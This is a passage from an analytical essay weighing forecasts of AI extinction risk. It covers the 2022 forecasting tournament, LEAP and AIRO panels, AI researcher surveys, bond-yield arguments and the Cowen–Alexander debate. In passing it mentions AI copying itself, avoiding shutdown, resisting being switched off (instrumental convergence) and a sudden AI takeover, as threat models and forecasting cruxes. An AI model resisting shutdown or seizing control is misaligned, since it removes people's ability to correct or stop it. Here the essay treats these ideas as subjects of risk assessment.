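This combines deference with discounting, and the discount mostly determines the result. Someone who hears 80% and halves it gets 40%, but to get 5% she has to divide it by sixteen. Another commenter suspected that 5% really meant "can't rule it out", and asked why people didn't choose one in a thousand.

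A standard discount could also encourage exaggeration. If listeners halve every estimate, a researcher who believes 40% has to say 80% for them to arrive at 40%. The employee raised this problem herself, though the other commenter saw no sign of it. And if a researcher has already lowered her figure to allow for her own mistakes, listeners who discount it again count the same doubt twice.

### The same test for sceptics

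Bensinger argued that machine learning researchers are mostly under pressure to call their work safe. They far outnumber the people working on extinction risk, and outsiders would naturally trust them as the experts. They also select themselves, much as apologists do, because someone who thinks advanced AI will kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it. An AI company can lose sales or attract regulation if people think its products are dangerous, though it may also gain if people think they are immensely powerful. Bensinger thought academics have the most to gain from ignoring the subject, since papers on it are hard to publish in leading journals.

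The same test applies to the critics. Bensinger thought that by 2023 the comfortable position among effective altruists was a medium estimate of the risk, high enough to take seriously but lower than MIRI's. Sempere's 10% and Garfinkel's few per cent both fit. But Garfinkel works at GovAI, a research organisation that seeks donations for work on governing AI, so he has some reason to make the risk sound larger.

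Money doesn't explain MIRI's pessimism well. MIRI started out trying to speed up AGI, among people who were enthusiastic about technology, and Bensinger says its first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped giving because he found it too gloomy. A conclusion that loses people support is harder to dismiss as self-serving, though it can still be wrong.

A reader who discounts pessimists because worrying is their job should also discount engineers whose job is to build AI. Doing so weakens the case for both a 95% risk and a 0.1% risk, but doesn't show where between them the answer lies. Evidence is more useful to her if it doesn't depend on trusting the person who offers it. For example, an engineer may have a financial incentive to call her system safe, but that incentive matters little if she publishes a test that outsiders can repeat.

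## Superforecasters and AI experts as tests of whose estimate to trust

For anyone who would rather defer than weigh the arguments about AI, the obvious groups to follow are AI experts, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who have shown that they can predict events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to wipe out humanity by 2100. The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'.

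### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, including 32 specialists in AI. The other experts worked on nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Everyone first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning before settling on their answers. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

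Forecasts that run as far as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers asked participants to predict what other participants would answer and rewarded those who came close. This gave people a reason to think hard about the long-range questions, but it rewarded accurate guesses about other people's opinions, so someone who thought everyone else was wrong gained nothing from being right.

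The organisers asked separately about a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and about extinction, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a global catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the second row by the first implies that the superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and the experts about 25%. These figures are rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the individual ratios. But they suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

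Months of debate barely narrowed the gap, although participants could win money by persuading each other. Neither group was ideal for judging the question. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts had probably heard the same arguments in the same places. The superforecasters had earned that title mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. Forecasters usually do well on such questions by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen, and it is hard to say whether that habit helps or hurts when they forecast AI in 2100.

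### Eight weeks on one disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why. It published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

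These participants forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which differs from both outcomes in the tournament. Matthews (2024) explained that the term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy less than 1% of its present size. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would fall far short of this.

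At the start, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.10% and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the arguments they had heard.

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that a failure to listen does not explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each side could also summarise the other's case well, though one reader of the report noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

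The two sides also agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

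The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, while the worried group saw a 40% chance. So the typical sceptic in this study thought AI was quite likely to go badly, but slowly. Many sceptics were worried even by their own low estimates for this century.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 1.2 points.

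It is hard to see how any single question could do much better. By the conjunction rule, when a warning sign appears, a sceptic's new credence can be at most her old credence divided by the probability she had given the sign:

P(catastrophe | sign) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(sign)

If she started at 0.12% and thought there was a 10% chance that testers would find dangerous abilities, the discovery couldn't take her above 1.2%. To reach the worried group's 20%, she would have to see something she had considered at most 0.6% likely. She could also decide that her original numbers were badly wrong, as people sometimes do, but there is no formula for when to do that.

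The Institute traced part of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. These are two of the reference classes that produced such different forecasts for Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the worried group did.

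Readers argued about what that last difference means. One suggested that worried people need long arguments because they predict a break with history, whereas a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another accepted this explanation but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when people need them to make their case. He took the sceptics' refusal to change their estimates as a strong sign that the argument was too weak. He added that the worried had more at stake personally, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by going from 0.1% to 2%.

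The point about incentives seems fair to me, but the sceptics' refusal to change their minds is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the organisers chose them for their scepticism. The 20% figure has the same selection problem, so it doesn't represent the opinion of AI experts in general.

The study does offer a real case like that of Lewis's Adam and Beatrice, who still disagree after hearing all of each other's reasons. The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but the average in log-odds is 1.7%. An outsider who considers the two groups equally reliable still has to choose between averages that differ by a factor of six.

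### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the groups' accuracy. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts tied. Both clearly beat educated members of the public, and both overestimated progress in climate technology.

They made the opposite mistake about AI. Three of the questions asked how well AI would do on the standard tests MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth asked about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to the results that occurred.

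| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they did not foresee the Olympiad result, which they gave an 8.6% chance. The groups tied overall, so the superforecasters must have done better on other subjects.

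Suppose a reader began by thinking that the experts and the superforecasters were equally likely to be the better guide to AI. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so she should now put a 79% chance on the experts being the better guide. If she weights the two groups' forecasts of extinction accordingly, her estimate rises from 1.7% to 2.4%. The other three results probably reflect the same error about the speed of AI as the Olympiad result, so it would be a mistake to multiply them in as well and become almost certain that the experts are the better guide. Even if she trusted the experts completely, her estimate would rise only to 3%.

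The accuracy check therefore matters little for choosing between the tournament's two medians for extinction, and much more for choosing between 0.12% and 20%. But the worried experts of 2023 were a different group, so the tournament experts' score doesn't apply to them.

It is also hard to test forecasts of very rare events. Suppose the superforecasters give each of 38 separate disasters a 0.38% chance, and the experts give each a 3% chance. If the superforecasters are right, the chance that none of the disasters happens is 87%. If the experts are right, it is 31%. So even if none happened, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by less than three to one. The tournament's resolved questions were about things like test scores and the cost of technology, not disasters of this kind, and someone can be excellent at answering such questions without any special insight into whether a superintelligence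 would kill people.

The errors about AI progress bear on one part of the sceptics' case. Some sceptics give a low figure for 2100 because they expect the dangerous period to come centuries later. If AI keeps advancing faster than forecast, they should expect some of that danger this century instead. Sceptics who think people will contain any damage have less reason to change their minds, and that belief was the main difference between the superforecasters and Carlsmith when they reviewed his six premises.

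Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. When Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with the results, the median forecast was basically right on two difficult benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

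But in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous math problems, before the end of the year, and AI has since solved one.

### What experts and AI models forecast in 2026

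The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel forecast catastrophes under two scenarios. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

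In September the Institute also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), for which leading AI models make similar forecasts. The figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) all concern a global catastrophe caused by AI, not extinction.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
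| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, 10 September | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. A deferential reader who is sure that progress will be rapid can correct for the experts' habit of underestimating AI by using their figures for that scenario, which raises her estimate of a catastrophe this century from 5% to 10%. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, as the 2022 experts' medians suggest, her estimate for extinction would be about 2.5%. This rough calculation combines two panels, but it shows that correcting the experts' mistakes about speed isn't enough to turn their view into a prediction of doom.

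The 5% for 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave for a similar catastrophe in 2022. But LEAP is a different and broader panel, and changing the membership can easily move a median by that much, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. Forecasters who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so involved in other dangers that few catastrophes would happen without it, while those who gave it a small share thought other causes remained serious threats on their own.

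Superforecasters on the panel were the least worried about extinction, but they thought smaller disasters were more likely than the experts did. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts said 62%, and the public 35%. Some panel members expected such an event to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Much of the case for a low estimate depends on that expectation, and the only evidence for it comes from other technologies.

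The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median of forecasts by four models, each of which does its own web research and submits a probability with a short explanation. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models also gave forecasts for a scenario in which AI capabilities improved faster than expected over the following six months, reaching a level they had given only a 25% chance. In that scenario, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was about 40% higher.

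Is there any reason to defer to superforecasters? In July 2026 a model matched them on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, rejects the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the test compares new AI forecasts with outdated human ones, and that AI models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own client work. The company admits that its client sample is small, and it has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts. But it also cites Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose professional forecasters have beaten the models in every quarterly competition.

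Even if the models are as good as the best humans on ordinary questions, questions about AI catastrophe differ in two ways. First, they are often conditional, asking how likely one thing is if another happens. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Institute had found AI forecasters significantly worse at such questions, though the experts he spoke to thought this skill was improving gradually. Second, they concern progress in AI, which good forecasters of both kinds keep getting wrong.

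The models' estimates are also far from independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, but letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its answer. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

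Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people have written. If so, matching estimates of 10% from 241 models are hardly better evidence than one model's estimate, and someone who defers to both the experts and the models counts the experts twice. AIRO's models could have the same problem, because they can look up what LEAP's experts said.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament and LEAP rely on selected participants, whereas AI Impacts, a research group, invited everyone who had recently published at the leading AI conferences. Its survey drew 2,778 participants in the autumn of 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered the question that Kauk also used, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Nine-tenths of the answers fell between 0% and 70%.

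A reader who wants to defer to AI researchers could therefore say either 5% or 16%, depending on which average she prefers. Both figures include disempowerment as well as extinction and have no deadline, so neither is comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction by 2100.

The answers also depended on the wording. AI Impacts asked other researchers in the same survey about extinction or disempowerment resulting specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader event, which is the same pattern as in the Linda experiment. Wording affected the timing estimates even more. The researchers as a group gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but when asked when every occupation could be fully automated, they said 2116.

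These gaps suggest that many researchers had no settled figure in mind and produced one when asked. Their answers still have some value, but it would be a mistake to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as the result of careful thought.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argues that asking for the probability of extinction encourages people to take the idea seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions reflected an existential-risk point of view. If other sceptics did the same, the average is too high. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods, and that a terse description of the 2022 survey may have contributed.

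Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part. If all the others would have answered 0%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 2.4% rather than 16.2%. So non-response could have inflated the average a great deal, but even in this extreme case the profession's average wouldn't amount to a confident dismissal.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers a more open question about their worries, and only 3% put existential risk first (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as very different from the usual story of frightened experts.

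The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL team says that its answers are useful for showing how researchers see the risks, not for predicting anything. The answers are a reason to defer to researchers about which problems are pressing now, but they don't give a reader a probability of extinction to adopt.

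The survey is also getting old. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the team collected the responses in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that time, 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse.

AI researchers sounded more worried in a more recent survey. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. We can't tell from this how likely they think extinction is, because someone who puts the risk at 2% might want to slow down, and so might someone whose main worry is unemployment or cyberattacks.

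### Who counts as an expert

Lewis's case for deferring to experts assumed that the experts had already heard the amateur's argument, as in his example of the economics student. That may not be true of AI experts. In a 2025 survey on why experts disagree about AI catastrophe, only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea in MIRI's argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off.

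Some of the other 79% surely knew the idea under another name. But a machine learning researcher who has never considered it is like an economist who hasn't heard the student's point. The researcher's skill at building AI makes his opinion good evidence about what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about whether MIRI's argument fails.

The least worried experts in that survey were also the least familiar with such concepts. This may be because understanding the problem makes people worried, as pessimists may conclude, or because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it, while those who dismiss the first article seldom read another. The survey results can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to teach the concepts to a random half of a group of researchers and see whether their estimates rose. The 2023 study came closest to this, and its sceptics'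 estimates went from 0.10% to 0.12% after weeks of exposure to the arguments.

Of the same experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This result is more robust than any of the probability estimates because it doesn't depend on how someone turns a vague worry into a number.

The people who know the arguments best work on preventing an AI catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in that field gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their estimates are still subject to the selection problem that Sempere described.

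A reader can follow Lewis's suggestion and divide the question rather than trust one group on all of it. On the speed of AI progress, the evidence favours AI experts over superforecasters, with some allowance for progress even faster than the experts expect. Whether governments and companies would contain a serious accident is closer to the political questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation, so their optimism deserves some weight there. No group has a track record on whether training can give a superintelligence safe goals. The people who have studied that question most are also the most strongly selected for being worried, so I would treat their answer more as a reason to examine the arguments than as an estimate to adopt.

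Deference has clear consequences for people with extreme estimates. Someone who is 95% sure of extinction would have to lower her estimate a lot whichever group she followed, since even the median safety leader gives only 25%, and that is for a broader outcome than extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 would probably have to raise it, because the superforecasters' median for extinction in the tournament was almost 400 times higher. Someone at 2% would go down if she followed the superforecasters and up if she followed the AI experts, and the forecasts that could be scored so far are a poor guide to which group is right about extinction.

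## Cowen and Alexander on what follows from not knowing, 2023

Someone who trusts none of these forecasts could decline to make one. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended something like this in a March 2023 essay on his blog Marginal Revolution, "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He called "radical agnosticism" the correct response to predictions of extinction, but concluded that AI development should go ahead. Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing how something will turn out is no reason to expect a good outcome.

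### The exchange

Cowen's case runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will change society as radically as fire or the printing press did.
2. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of those technologies, and nobody can foresee the effects of AI.
3. Every specific story about the future is therefore unlikely, including the stories in which AI kills everyone.
4. Long arguments about doom make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how a society collapses than how a transformed one would hold together.
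5. Americans have enjoyed decades of safety and slow technological change, but that period is ending whatever they decide about AI.
6. AI could bring immense benefits, and if Americans hold back, China may take the lead.

Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge," though he expected a lot of harm along the way. The printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he thinks anyone replaying history would still accept it. He favours work on alignment and has funded some of it.

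Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, thought Cowen had inferred "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He gave the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to feel safe. If the future is unpredictable, good outcomes are as hard to predict as bad ones, so anyone who calls extinction a "distant possibility" needs another reason. Alexander considered and rejected three that Cowen might give: that things rarely wipe out humanity, that extinction is only one possibility among many, and that a danger should be given zero probability until someone proves it.

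Cowen responded the same week, in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), that this was a gross misrepresentation. He said Alexander had ignored his point that AI was coming anyway, had not dealt with China or historical reasoning, and had left out Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for situations in which nobody can calculate the odds. Cowen added that people can't make AI safer until they have seen more of it.

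The complaint is partly fair. Cowen's case for going ahead depends heavily on steps 5 and 6, and Alexander says almost nothing about them. But those steps are reasons to accept the danger and don't make it smaller. Only step 3 could do that, and it fails because extinction is an outcome that many specific futures share. If there were a thousand detailed futures, each with a 0.1% chance, and humans died out in 300 of them, the chance of extinction would be 30%, even though each future is very unlikely.

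Step 4 fits badly with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, in which eight weeks of argument left the worried group slightly less pessimistic.

Cowen was also not a consistent agnostic. If nobody can calculate the odds, he is no more justified in calling the risk "distant" than Alexander is in putting it at 33%. In the same essay, he predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. A month earlier, in *AGI risk and Austrian subjectivism* (2023), he had given a separate reason for doubt, that AI will never acquire an "internal" voice. This claim about AI itself may explain his calm better than his view that the odds are unknown.

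### Why equal chances give no single answer

One traditional rule for someone with no information is to give every possibility the same probability. Alexander relies on it when he says that someone who has no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should put the probability at 50%. For AI, the probability this rule gives depends on how one lists the possibilities.

| Outcomes treated as equally likely | Chance of extinction |
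| --- | --- |
| Humanity survives, or it dies out | 50% |
| Ten outcomes, one of them extinction | 10% |
| A hundred outcomes, one of them extinction | 1% |
| Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of extinction, plus survival | 83% |

Alexander objects that the list of a hundred lets an optimist lower the probability of extinction by dividing survival into more varieties, or a pessimist raise it by dividing up extinction, without either learning anything about AI. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists or customers for our uranium, but thinking of more such possibilities doesn't make their ship any safer. The objection also applies to Alexander's own 50%. If a bloxor must be exactly one of greeblic, wuggish or plonk, giving each a 50% chance makes the total 150%.

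Agreeing to count just two outcomes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a woman knows nothing about the chance of extinction over the next century, so she treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Her average is 50%. If she instead assumes that the risk is the same every year, and treats every value of that yearly risk x as equally likely, her chance of surviving the century is the average of (1 − x)¹⁰⁰, which is 1/101. Changing only the unit of time has raised her estimate of the chance of extinction from 50% to about 99%.

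Equal chances make sense for a die because its faces are physically alike. Survival and extinction have no such symmetry, so a person who starts with a 50% or 10% chance of extinction has chosen a number that doesn't follow from her ignorance. With strong evidence the choice hardly matters, but the evidence about extinction is weak. Suppose she learns something that is ten times as likely if AI is deadly as if it is safe. A starting estimate of 50% then rises to 91%, 10% rises to 53%, and 1% rises only to 9%.

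### Burden of proof and survival so far

In a podcast linked in his post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that people worried about AI risk needed to make a more convincing case. He asked them for a mathematical model of the danger, and *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* invited bets on whether he would acknowledge one by October 2023. A model would at least make their assumptions easier to check. But the request is odd if nobody can foresee where AI will lead, because Cowen would then have little reason to believe the model's results.

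His request puts the burden of proof on the people who see a danger. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this kind of dispute "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes there is no risk until someone demonstrates one, and the other assumes there is a risk until someone demonstrates safety.

Burdens of proof are rules for making decisions. Criminal courts place the burden on the prosecution because people consider it worse to convict an innocent man than to free a guilty one, so a juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty can still vote to acquit. Medicines regulators place it on the manufacturer, who must show that a drug is safe before selling it. Neither rule is an estimate of how likely guilt or harm is. Similarly, a failure to prove that AI is dangerous lowers the probability of danger only to the extent that proof would have turned up by now if the danger were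 real.

Humanity's survival so far is a poor guide to the danger from superintelligence, though it looks like a firmer default. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so people who think one would kill everyone and people who think it would be harmless both expect humanity to have survived until now. Our survival therefore doesn't favour either view. It is better evidence about dangers that were present all along, such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next one at about 0.03%, which is a reasonable figure for those dangers.

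### What interest rates can reveal

Cowen has also drawn attention to an argument for deferring to investors. In *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), two months before his essay, he shared the work of three economists. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reasoned that people who expect to be dead soon have no reason to save, and people who expect to be fabulously rich have little. Either belief would make savings scarce and so push up real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. In the simplest version,

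r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is economic growth, σ is the preference for steady consumption, and ρ is how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The actual 30-year rate in the US at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Either AI was unlikely to transform the world within 30 to 50 years, or investors were making a mistake easily worth $1 trillion.

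The formula also shows how much a fear of extinction should matter. A constant yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ almost one for one.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Percentage points added to the 30-year rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

A rate of 1.6% is hard to reconcile with investors being 90% sure of extinction within thirty years, but it can't be used to tell a 5% risk from a 10% risk. The formula predicted 3% for ordinary growth, which was already 1.4 points too high, and that error is four times what a 10% risk would add. Deferring to bond investors should therefore make someone who is nearly certain of doom in the next few decades less confident, but hardly affect someone at 10%.

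Investors may also have overlooked the danger. When Yudkowsky gave an example of a price that outsiders can't beat, he chose one that traders can profit from correcting within months. But a trader who bets on rising interest rates because she expects extinction makes money only if other investors become frightened while she can still spend it. She could borrow and spend now instead, but one household's borrowing won't move the market for US government debt. So the price will reflect the beliefs of the people who control most of the money, and they may hardly have thought about the danger.

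Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. Their best evidence is about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So the danger of an early death does change how people plan, provided they know about it and believe it is real.

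The link between growth and interest rates is also weaker than the formula implies. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker points out that if AI greatly improves the things people can buy, a dollar may bring more pleasure in the future than today, which would give people a reason to save more.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin noted that the 30-year real interest rate had reached 2.75% by March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considered that level historically normal and thought monetary policy probably explained the rise since the pandemic. If fear of extinction had caused the entire increase since 2022, the increase would imply a 29% chance of extinction within thirty years. That explanation is very unlikely, but the interest rate alone can't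 rule it out.

Sudden changes in interest rates might be more informative than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks, with drops of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner.

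On the simple theory, falling yields mean investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Nobody can tell from the yields which extreme they had in mind. In an earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi showed that "doom" and "bliss" affect prices identically, because investments are worthless both to the dead and to people who can already have anything they want.

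Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No", based on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. Andrews and Farboodi themselves think investors may take the possibility seriously, because the releases moved the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI.

Other economists can explain the fall without pessimism about growth. According to The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, faster growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending, which makes government debt safer and lowers its yield. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Yet Maresca had found in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) that expecting such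 AI would raise interest rates substantially. As long as reasonable models predict opposite effects on interest rates, an outsider can't infer much about extinction from bond yields.

### Should worried people bet on a crash?

In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests that people who worry about AGI should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay off only if the stock market falls a long way, and keep the rest of their portfolio invested as usual. He thinks many or most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which they could sell the options at a profit. Since few of them buy such options, he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to go so badly.

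He was answering Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it will kill everyone. Those beliefs don't favour betting against shares. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay off if the market rises sharply.

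Put options lose money in a boom and are useless after extinction, so they help only if a crash comes first and leaves time to spend the proceeds. Cowen's challenge is a good one for anybody who predicts a series of visible disasters, but it is much weaker against someone who expects a boom followed by a sudden takeover.

### Belief and action

Uncertainty is a reason to keep an estimate away from both 0% and 100%, but it doesn't determine a figure in between or justify treating a low one as neutral. Anyone who wants to narrow the range, whether or not they publish the result, needs evidence about AI itself, such as how reliably training controls what systems try to do.

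What to do depends on more than the probability. Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not, and there is a 5% chance that it is not. Adopting it now has an expected value of

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

If waiting reduces the benefit to 95 but reveals whether the technology is safe, people can abandon it if it isn't, and the expected value rises to 0.95 × 95, or about 90. If waiting reveals nothing and they adopt it anyway, the value falls to about 40. The case for delay therefore depends on learning about the technology's safety in time to act on it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a related result by Acemoglu and Lensman for disasters short of extinction, which is that society should adopt a risky technology gradually and see what happens if it can't reverse the adoption.

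Cowen's remark that safety researchers need further AI progress to study supports this gradual approach at least as well as it supports plunging ahead, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. His point about China is harder to answer. If a rival would release the same technology anyway, a country that delays gives up the benefits without avoiding the disaster.

In 2023 Cowen saw no prospect of international cooperation, and in 2026 he still expected the logic of the technology to set the pace more than politics or economics. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can choose to slow down a little, but it is weak evidence that rival governments could agree to wait for years. Someone who accepts Alexander's 33% risk but thinks such an agreement is impossible might work on alignment research, while someone who puts the risk at 3% but thinks an agreement is achievable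 might campaign for a pause.

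## Nuclear fission, particle colliders and Covid as earlier dangers without precedent

Defenders of confident warnings about AI say that epistemic modesty fails when a danger is new, because experts judge what is likely from a past in which the danger never occurred. Nobody can test this claim on superintelligence yet, but people have argued over other dangers without precedent, and we now know who was right about several of them.

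### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's idea

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

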